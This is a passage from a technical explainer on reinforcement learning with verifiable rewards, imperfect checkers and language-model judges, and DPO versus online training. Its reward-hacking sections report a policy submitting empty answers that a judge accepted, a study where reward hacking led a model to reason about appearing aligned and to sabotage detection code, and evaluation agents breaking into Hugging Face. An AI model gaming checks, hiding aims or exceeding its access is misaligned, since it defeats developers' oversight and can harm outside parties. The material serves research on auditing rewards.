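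The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with PPO, GRPO and four other methods, and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. On held-out questions, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. Sampling 32 responses per question instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Raising the sampling temperature to make the trained model's output as varied as the base model's did not close the gap either. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although one might expect the penalty to preserve variety. Yue and colleagues tried only one coefficient, 0.001, so this result may not hold for stronger penalties.

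By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$. Those solutions contained reasoning that the base model rarely or never produced.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

A high pass@k can come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. If base models guess more often than trained ones, comparing the two at large $k$ overstates how well the base models reason. Cai and colleagues cite researchers who make this argument and who find that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning when the metric takes the working into account.

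To check whether the models had guessed their answers, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, after one unclear case was excluded, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore explains little of the GSM8K result, but the AIME sample is too small to tell. The programming results show the same pattern and are better evidence, because a program that passes every test is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

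Others object that the training runs were too short. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that in *ProRL*, a 2025 project on prolonged training, the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but levelled off on others. The survey concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

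*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a way that training could extend that range. It argues that RLVR makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, and that these combine into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. If a problem needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the problem about six times in a million attempts, so 256 samples will almost certainly contain no success. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the hard problem 35 per cent of the time. One could describe this as a new ability or as an improvement in ten existing ones.

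The formula for the optimal policy does not settle the question. It implies that a response with zero probability stays at zero, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal argument that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model never gives a correct answer. But a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, and training on one problem changes its answers to others.

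### Rewards that ignore correctness

Some experiments in 2025 made the gains harder to interpret. Researchers trained Qwen maths models with "spurious" rewards, such as rewarding responses at random or rewarding wrong answers. The models' scores on maths benchmarks still rose substantially, while other model families gained little.

Improvement from a coin-toss reward is especially puzzling. The reward is independent of the response, so the advantage is too, and the expected policy gradient is zero. Any consistent improvement must come from another part of the algorithm, such as clipping, which treats rising and falling probabilities differently, and it must rely on abilities the model already had.

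The leading explanation for why the models had so much to draw on is contamination, meaning that the benchmark problems and their answers were in the pretraining data. If so, almost any training that makes a model more likely to recall the answers will raise its score. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites a study whose title attributes the effect to "memorization shortcuts". Contamination would also affect the pass@k comparisons, because a base model that has memorised an answer may produce it at least once in 256 samples. It may not explain everything, since training might also make a model use a way of solving problems that suits it, whatever the reward.

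A developer can measure the problem by repeating a training run with random rewards and testing both models on questions written after the base model's training data ended. Any gain that the random rewards also produce is not evidence that the model learned from the verifier.

### The evidence from 2026

Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models. One problem is worth 3.3 points on either AIME test, so this is closer to no change than to a real decline.

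Their own method first samples 256 answers to each training question to find the questions the model rarely or never solves. It fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these questions, then applies GRPO to questions of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. This shows that a few demonstrations can make RLVR much more productive, but because the new solutions came from a teacher, the result also supports Yue and colleagues' distinction between RLVR and learning from a stronger model.

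*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) presents the strongest evidence for the other side. During standard RLVR, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, both in a validation set similar to the training data and in a separate benchmark. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Some of the apparent gains may be luck. If the base model has a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60 per cent of the time, and it would have a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem in a second set of 256. But the paper also reports that restricting updates to the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which cannot be explained by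 selecting problems on which the base model was unlucky.

According to the paper, the cause is overtraining on problems that the model can already solve. The slope of pass@k with respect to the success rate $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. At $k = 256$, the slope is about 198 when $p$ is 0.1 per cent, 20 when it is 1 per cent, and practically zero when it is 12.5 per cent. Further training on a problem with a 12.5 per cent success rate can raise pass@1 a great deal but can barely raise pass@256, and it may make the model's answers to other problems less varied.

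*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* examines a model's internal representations rather than how many problems it solves. It finds that RLVR changes the distribution of the model's final outputs but not its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. This fits the sharpening account, though arithmetic is a narrow test of reasoning.

The evidence therefore suggests that standard RLVR mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. It can also enable the model to solve some new problems, particularly when the training questions are difficult, but models tend to lose the ability to solve about as many others in ordinary runs. It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest systems, because Yue and colleagues' models had at most 32 billion parameters and developers of leading models may train for much longer.

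Before training, a developer can draw 256 samples for each of a few hundred training questions. Questions that the model always answers correctly waste computation. Training on questions it solves once in every few attempts will quickly improve pass@1. Training on questions it solves once in a hundred attempts can extend the range of questions it can solve, but requires larger groups or repeated sampling. If most questions have no success in 256 samples, the developer should add demonstrations or easier questions first.

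## Testing whether a checker or judge rewards the right thing

A verifier, like a reward model, is a stand-in for utility, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection gives no reward to a correct response, usually because the answer is in a form that the program does not recognise. A false acceptance rewards a wrong response, usually because the test is too weak. For example, if the tests for a leap-year function cover only 2023 and 2024, a function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, even though it wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year.

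The developer cannot detect either mistake from the pass rate during training, because the program that makes the mistakes also computes the pass rate. The developer has to find out separately how often each mistake happens and whether the policy can learn to cause it.

### How checker errors affect training

Suppose 5 per cent of a policy's responses to a hard question are correct, and the checker accepts 2 per cent of wrong responses and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are correct, and the checker rewards 45 of them. It also rewards 19 of the 950 wrong responses. So 19 of the 64 rewarded responses, or about 30 per cent, are wrong.

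The same checker looks much better on an easier question. When half of the responses are correct, only 2 per cent of the rewarded ones are wrong, compared with 69 per cent when 1 per cent of the responses are correct. So a checker that worked well on ordinary questions can give mostly false rewards on the hardest ones, which are the questions a developer most wants the model to learn from.

Policy gradient training can still work if the errors are random. A correct response earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.02, so the difference is 0.88 instead of 1. Before any rescaling, the expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by 12 per cent, though each estimate is noisier. Random errors do more harm to SFT on the accepted samples, because one round trained to convergence would give a policy that is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

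In practice, a verifier's errors usually follow a pattern that the policy can learn. In the running example, suppose the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, but half the time it fails to find the final answer in A (correct and explained) because the explanation surrounds it. A then gets an average reward of 0.5, while B (correct without working) gets 1. At $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy produces B 89 per cent of the time and A only 8 per cent, for an expected utility of 1.05, compared with 1.37 under an accurate verifier. These false rejections teach the model to stop explaining, even though the verifier never rewards a wrong answer.

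Systematic false acceptances by a checker are often less damaging than the same fault in a reward model, because every pass earns a reward of 1, however the policy obtained it. If a program wrongly accepted D (wrong but flattering), D would only tie with A and B, whereas the faulty reward model scored it above them. D's share would rise to only 2 per cent as $\beta$ approached zero. This advantage can disappear on hard questions. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and finds an exploit once in 100, the resulting policy uses the exploit ten times out of eleven as $\beta$ approaches zero.

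### Measured error rates

Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on responses from a strong open model. More than 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86 per cent of the correct answers on average, and 78 per cent on the most difficult of the four maths datasets. On general science questions, the figure fell below 60 per cent. A checker may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90 degrees.

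Huang and colleagues also found that checkers recognised a smaller share of correct answers as the models improved, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. A checker that was adequate at the start of a project may therefore hold back a later model. The 99 per cent figure also depends on the model, since a model that is rarely right produces many more wrong answers that the checker could accept.

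Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked only at responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. They sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 maths problems, and asked two language models to review the 226,000 rejected responses that had the required answer format. Both models judged 87,000 of these, or 38.5 per cent, to be correct. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake in the models' judgements. The paper's abstract presents the 38.5 per cent as a share of all responses, but the 87,000 are less than 9 per cent of all the responses sampled. Differences in wording caused the most wrongful rejections, followed by formatting and notation.

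During GRPO training, the checker rejected correct answers in about 20 per cent of all samples. Early on, it rejected every response to half of the questions, whereas language-model annotators found no correct response for 35 per cent. GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its samples fail, so these errors also removed useful questions from training. Xu and colleagues added a small language model to review the rejections, which raised pass rates by up to 10 per cent on a benchmark of answers that are hard to check.

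Using a language model to do all the checking can produce many more errors than using a rule-based checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports errors on 500 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. The rule-based checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances. A language model checking the same answers made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. The 81 answers it falsely rejected were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and it accepted at least 40 per cent of the wrong ones.

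Other language models are far more accurate checkers, and the choice of checker matters most when answers are complicated. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three checkers. They used two sets of training problems, one with mostly short, numerical answers and the other with answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. The table gives average scores over several maths and science benchmarks.

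| Checker | Agreement with people on disputed answers | After training on short answers | After training on complicated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Rule-based program | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small model fine-tuned to check answers | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The agreement figures come from 168 answers on which the rule-based program and OpenAI's o3 model had disagreed, so the program's 6 per cent is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary answers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude from the third row that a slightly imperfect checker can ruin training, but a checker with 83 per cent agreement on selected hard cases may have a large and systematic fault. The comparison also favours GPT-OSS-120B, because its majority vote supplied the reference answers for the complicated problems. Even so, the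 second most accurate checker in the table made the model worse than it had been before training.

### When the policy finds the errors

A test on stored answers measures the errors a checker happens to make on them, but training makes the policy more likely to produce whatever answers the checker wrongly rewards. Earning reward in a way that does not serve its purpose is called reward hacking. Huang and colleagues observed it while trying to improve a checker. In their hybrid checker, a rule-based program judged each answer first and a language model reviewed only the rejections. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as reviewer, the policy averaged 57.3 per cent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 per cent with rules alone.

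They then fine-tuned the reviewer on labelled examples. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 68 to 73 per cent, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 49 to 62 per cent. Yet the policy did worse, with a best average of 55.6 per cent. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, but scores from GPT-4o, which was not used in training, did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, and the reviewer accepted them.

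Huang and colleagues then tested many model-based checkers with 13 kinds of deliberately invalid answer. Checkers that wrote out their reasoning before deciding were often easy to mislead, and one accepted 78 per cent of the answers of one kind. Larger models were usually harder to fool, though a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in maths still accepted 12 per cent on average. Two checkers that gave a verdict without written reasoning accepted about 1 per cent or less in each of the main categories. When the researchers trained a policy with one of these two, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout training. Both had also been fine-tuned on checking, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the earlier failure.

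The ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reviewer also failed many of these tests, although no policy had exploited it in training. The researchers suggest that their policies were not capable enough to find its weaknesses. A training run without exploitation is therefore limited evidence that a stronger model would not exploit the checker.

Reward hacking can also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. In Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), researchers gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, in synthetic documents or in its prompt, and then trained it in real coding environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them, and it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing a coding check. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about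 appearing aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12 per cent of the time.

After RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat, but problems remained in tasks where it used tools. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still hacked. Anthropic's researchers selected vulnerable environments and supplied the hints, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary training produces this misbehaviour. The results are still a reason to repair a faulty checker, even when cheating on the task itself would do no harm.

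Evaluations have the same weakness as training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked.

### Rubrics and language-model judges

For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each response. Whoever writes the rubric can choose the wrong criteria, and the model can misjudge whether a response meets them. But a rubric gives partial credit and, unlike a single score, shows the developer which criteria a response met.

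Suppose a rubric for the maths question gives one point each for a correct answer, a clear explanation and an encouraging tone. A scores 2, B scores 1 and C (wrong) scores 0. If the judge mistakes flattery for encouragement, D scores 1, the same as a correct answer alone. A wrong answer with a fluent explanation and an encouraging tone would score 2, as much as A. The policy can often satisfy the easier criteria, explanation and tone, on every question, so training may improve those before correctness.

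A developer can also let the judge choose the criteria. The judge may score responses one at a time or compare them with each other. Comparison suits open-ended tasks, as it does for human raters, but the result can depend on which response the judge sees first. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore had their judge compare each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

In this experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own responses to 1,000 real user prompts. After training, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.5 to 43.9 per cent, slightly above the 43.0 per cent achieved with the better of two conventional reward models. But GPT-4o chose the winners. If GPT-4o and the smaller model favoured the same superficial qualities, the policy could learn those qualities and score higher without giving better responses. Ruling this out would require human judges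 or tasks with known answers.

### Judges trained on the policy's own samples

Aggarwal and colleagues put more effort into the judge for mathematics in their method, RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model). They sampled 16 responses per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they intended to train. GPT-OSS-120B marked each response as correct or incorrect, and the researchers selected 18,774 responses, balanced between the two labels. They then used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model to reason about a response and give a verdict, with a reward of 1 whenever the verdict matched the label. Finally, they trained the policy on 3,000 problems whose answers a program could not check, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge did not see the reference answers.

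The judgement in RLLM comes originally from GPT-OSS-120B. If that model consistently accepts a certain kind of faulty argument, the judge is rewarded for accepting it too.

These are the average scores of the policy on five maths competitions, with and without the 2024 contest from HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT:

| Source of the reward | All five | Without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
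| No further training | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| 32B judge, not specially trained | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| 32B judge trained on a weaker model's responses | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| 32B judge trained on a stronger model's responses | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| 32B judge trained on the policy's own responses | 43.4 | 45.9 |

The competitions have known answers, so these gains were measured without relying on another judge. Replacing the reward model with a large reasoning judge raised the score by almost six points. Training the judge on the policy's responses added another 1.5, and Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that this on-policy training is essential. The last column shows that most of the added advantage comes from one small contest, which makes their conclusion less secure. Without that contest, the judge trained on the policy's responses is only 0.2 points ahead of the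 one that wasn't.

The evidence that a judge should be more capable than the policy is somewhat better. When the 1.7-billion-parameter policy judged itself, its average rose from 35.2 to 38.8. Training that judge on its own responses brought no further gain, with the policy averaging 37.8. A judge that cannot solve a problem may still recognise some mistakes, but the extra training did not teach this one to recognise more.

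The trained judge given reference answers was right 92 per cent of the time on a held-out set, about ten percentage points more than the one without them. But the policies trained with the two judges scored almost the same, 43.2 and 43.4. As with reward models, accuracy on stored responses was a poor guide to the outcome of training.

### The likelihood of a reference answer

A developer who has reference answers but no way to check equivalence can use the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes its reasoning $z$, and the reward is how likely it then finds the reference answer $a^*$:

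$$r(z) = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z).$$

Whoever wrote the reference supplies the judgement about what to say, while the policy itself measures how well its reasoning leads there. The policy does not need to write an answer, and one pass of the network over the reference gives the score. The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

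The left-hand part is a policy gradient that favours helpful reasoning. The right-hand part is SFT on the reference answer.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with the plain probability of the reference and with an ordinary reward of 1 for a matching answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark.

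| Reward | Always choosing the likeliest token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| 1 for a matching answer | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Probability of the reference | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Log-probability of the reference | 56.8 | 44.2 |

Models trained on the three rewards perform about equally well when they always choose the most likely token. With sampling, the model trained on log-probability does much worse because the logarithm heavily penalises very low probabilities. Lowering the probability of the reference answer from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent reduces the plain-probability reward by about 0.01, but the log-probability reward by about 4.6. The model trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. It is also less often confidently wrong, which is useful if a developer wants to use its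 probabilities to measure uncertainty.

The plain probability of the reference answer is useless as a reward when the answer is long, such as a written proof. Before training, the Llama model in the study gave each token of a reference proof an average log-probability of about −1.29. At that rate, the probability of a 200-token proof is about $10^{-112}$. The reward is therefore practically zero for every line of reasoning, so it can't teach the policy to favour one over another.

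The log-probability still gives a usable signal there, but the policy learned to do without reasoning, which fell from an average of 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Its fit to the reference proofs was no better than with SFT. At the start of training, shorter reasoning correlated with a higher log-probability, which may have pushed the policy towards writing less. A KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning prevented the collapse but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier project with a related reward eventually beat SFT on long answers, after training for about ten times as long.

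The reward did go up, so the collapse is not cheating. But it shows that reasoning is rewarded only for helping to reproduce a particular text. A sound proof that takes a different route earns little, and reasoning that makes the reference more likely for a bad reason earns a lot. For long answers, success was also measured by the likelihood of the reference, so the results don't show whether a reader would have found the proofs any better.

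### Auditing a reward before and during training

A developer can catch many of these faults with a routine that costs little compared with the training itself:

1. **Try to fool the checker before training.** Give it empty responses, answers to other questions and plausible wrong answers. Give it correct answers in unusual forms as well. Repeat this whenever the policy or the checker changes.
2. **Read high-scoring samples by hand.** Choose many of them from questions with a low pass rate, where false acceptances make up the largest share of rewards. In the example with 5 per cent correct responses, about 30 of 100 rewarded samples would be wrong. Finding none in 100 still leaves room for an error rate of about 3 per cent. Read some rejected samples too, since the pass rate cannot show which of them were correct.
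3. **Keep a hidden second check.** At each checkpoint, score perhaps 1,000 fresh responses with a method that never contributes to the reward, such as unseen tests, a different kind of model or a person. A growing gap between the two scores is a better warning than the level of either one.
4. **Log every part of the reward separately.** A total can rise by 0.3 while correctness falls by 0.1 and marks for style rise by 0.4.
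5. **Gate secondary rewards on correctness.** Give marks for style, format or brevity only to responses that have passed the main check.

The second check should make different mistakes from the first. GPT-4o was useful to Huang and colleagues because it did not accept the empty answers that their fine-tuned reviewer accepted, as a copy of the reviewer would have done. The developer should also use the hidden check sparingly, since choosing the best of a hundred checkpoints by its score mildly optimises against it.

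Verma describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, he advises looking at the components of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour before changing the algorithm. He also warns about small evaluations, because a ranking based on 36 examples changed when he used 500.

A gate multiplies the whole reward by the result of the main check:

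$$r = c\,(1 + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \cdots),$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the $s_k$ are the secondary scores, and the $w_k$ are their weights. With the rubric from earlier, A still scores 2 and B scores 1, but D now scores 0 however encouraging the judge finds it. The gate also makes use of groups in which every answer is correct, because the extra point for explanation favours A over B.

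The gate is only as good as the main check, and it doesn't help when every response in a group fails. In that case, using easier questions or a few demonstrations to get training started is safer than awarding marks for style or effort, which would reward the policy for wrong answers on the questions where it has the fewest right ones.

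## Choosing a method: what controlled comparisons show

A developer with a set of comparisons can fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, or skip both steps and use DPO. Most developers of leading models take the longer route, and it usually gives better results, even though a reward model cannot hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

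### Why the two routes should tie

Suppose the reward models a developer can fit are exactly the implicit rewards of the policies the developer can train. Then fitting a reward model and running DPO both search the same set of functions for the one that makes the comparisons most likely, so the fitted reward is the implicit reward of the DPO policy, up to a constant for each prompt. That policy is already optimal for its implicit reward, so reinforcement learning on the reward model produces the same policy.

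The proof requires exact optimisation and a policy network that can represent the best fit, but not unlimited data. The tie holds whether there are a hundred comparisons or a million, even if they leave out important responses. When raters compared only A (correct and explained) with B (correct without working), the DPO loss allowed a policy that mostly gave D (wrong but flattering). A reward model from the matching class could fit those comparisons just as well while giving D an inflated score, and reinforcement learning would produce the same flattering policy. The theorem does not establish which of several equally good fits a training run will find.

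Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations. A method called SPIN trains on pairs that rank a demonstration above the model's own response. In its linear form, the term for the model's own responses averages to zero, so the expected update is the same as in SFT.

### The experiment

To test the theory, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text, using the human comparisons from the 2020 summarisation project. They kept almost everything the same between the two routes. The policies and the reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. Both routes also optimised the DPO loss with identical settings.

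For the offline route, the researchers applied that loss to the human comparisons. For the online route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. They repeated the training with three random seeds and had GPT-4o judge the results.

Online training clearly outperformed offline training, although in theory the two should perform equally well. Both used the same number of updates, so that does not explain the difference. GPT-4o's preferences do not explain it either, since the online policies also scored better on the training objective itself. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any further human labels.

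### Five explanations that fall short

Some researchers think that feedback on a policy's own responses is more useful than feedback on stored ones. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on the new responses come from a reward model trained on the stored data, so they contain no new information. With unlimited computing power, a developer could compute the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling at all. But computing power is limited, so the samples may still be useful in practice.

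Another explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy when some responses are missing from the comparisons. This probably contributes, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap. SimPO also performs well on several benchmarks without a reference policy.

Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem. Extra data can make a solution easier to find even when the data are redundant, just as a few more filled squares make a Sudoku easier without changing its answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online run and having the reward model label the new responses, but the win rate barely changed.

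Reward models may also make better use of varied data, since the original comparisons included summaries from many models. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which every summary came from the SFT policy and GPT-4o chose the winners. One online round starting from the SFT policy now only matched offline DPO, but a round starting from the offline DPO policy still improved that policy.

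Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, which gives one score to a finished response, with a reward that sums a policy's log-probabilities over the response's tokens. The ordinary model was more accurate on held-out comparisons and better at picking the best of $n$ responses. Measuring the token-based reward relative to a reference policy, as DPO does, made it less accurate still. But these differences already appear on comparisons like those in the training data, so better generalisation to unfamiliar responses cannot be their original cause.

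### Judging may be easier to learn than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good response is easier to recognise than to produce, a difference known as the generation–verification gap. In their maze example, a reward model needs only enough examples to learn that a path should reach the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction.

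If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will need fewer examples to judge responses well than a directly fitted policy will need to produce good ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In effect, this limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. DPO also fits a reward, but it must express that reward through the probability of each token, which is harder to learn for the reason that Shi and colleagues give.

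Swamy and colleagues checked several consequences of this idea:

- **Small judges.** A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of $n$ summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.
- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, producing a summary should be hardly any harder than judging it. Online training improved the offline DPO policy by about one percentage point at most.
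- **A reward that is hard to learn.** ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference written by a person. To judge by this measure, a reward model would have to know the references, and a policy that knew them could simply copy them. Online training brought no improvement here, though another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.
- **Less data.** When the researchers trained both routes on smaller fractions of the comparisons, online training stayed 10 to 12 points ahead.

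These results fit the explanation, but they could also have other causes. A two-word summary leaves little room for improvement after offline DPO. On the ROUGE-L task, the reward model was probably inaccurate, which would remove the advantage of online training under almost any theory. The small judges may have done well because the labels were too noisy for a larger network to help. Nobody measured how complex the reward models and policies were. If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with enough comparisons, but the experiment never reached that point. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

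### Fresh samples or a different loss?

Swamy and colleagues' online route differs from their offline one in having both a reward model and new responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, come closer to separating these two factors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with a verifier, and on real user requests with an existing reward model. Even in their offline runs, the verifier or reward model chose the pairs from responses that the starting model had generated. The online DPO runs used the same verifier or reward model, but generated new responses with the current policy before every update. In the semi-online runs, they copied the current policy to the machines that generate responses only once every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

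| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

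Fresh responses account for roughly half of online DPO's gain. On Math500, the score rises by 6.3 points with offline DPO and by another 5.0 with fresh responses. The corresponding gains are 25.9 and 29.9 points on AlpacaEval, and 10.4 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard.

The choice between the DPO loss and GRPO matters less, and neither is better on every benchmark. GRPO is 0.6 points behind online DPO on Math500 and 7.9 behind on AlpacaEval, but 3.9 ahead on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that pairs every correct response with every wrong one, and tried adding that version's loss to GRPO's. Neither made a substantial difference on the maths task.

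The responses don't need to come from the latest version of the policy. On maths, responses from a policy up to 100 updates old worked as well as responses from the current one. On user requests, updating the generator only every 100 steps made training unstable, but updating it every 10 steps was nearly as good as updating it every step in three of the four sets of scores. The exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. Updating the generator less often saves time because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues.

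These figures come from one starting model, and the standard errors for maths measure variation between samples from a trained model, not between training runs. The gains on user requests may also include some reward hacking, because the reward model gave long answers higher scores and the online policies' responses grew longer. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but perhaps not for every other feature that raised scores from both the reward model and the judges.

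Offline and online DPO both used a separate judge here, so having one cannot explain the difference in their results. They differed in which responses the judge scored. Swamy and colleagues' experiment with a narrow dataset also suggests that this matters. The stored pairs already came from the SFT policy, and new samples from that policy brought no advantage, while samples from the improved policy did. A reward model may contain useful information about responses that the policy has only just begun to give, but the developer benefits only by generating and scoring those responses. With a verifier, each new score also adds information that the stored pairs did not contain.

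### Training on both kinds of reward

Lanchantin and colleagues also combined the two tasks, scoring the maths problems with the verifier and the user requests with the reward model. All of these runs used online DPO.

| Training | Math500 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| User requests only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| User requests, then maths | 54.7 | 62.3 |
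| Maths, then user requests | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training on user requests alone lowered the maths score by 12 points. Training on maths and user requests together kept nearly all the improvement in maths and scored higher on Arena-Hard than training on user requests alone. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model was level with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, where the larger model scored 56.4, but well behind it on Math500, where the larger model scored 67.2.

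It isn't clear how much of the Arena-Hard gain comes from mixing the rewards, because the combined run also used far more data. It used 50,000 user requests and 100,000 maths problems, while the run on user requests alone used 1,000. The case for mixing is stronger for maths, where leaving out the verifier clearly made results worse.

### Does SFT memorise?

A developer with demonstrations and a verifier has to choose between SFT and reinforcement learning (RL). The best-known comparison is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and tested it on altered versions of them. One task is a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task is street navigation, where the model trained with compass directions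 and was tested with "left" and "right". The tests also changed the colour of the cards and the city. SFT and RL started from the same SFT checkpoint and used equal amounts of computation.

| Task | Change at test time | Start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | Rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | Rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Type of direction | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
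| Navigation, images | Type of direction | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, images | Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

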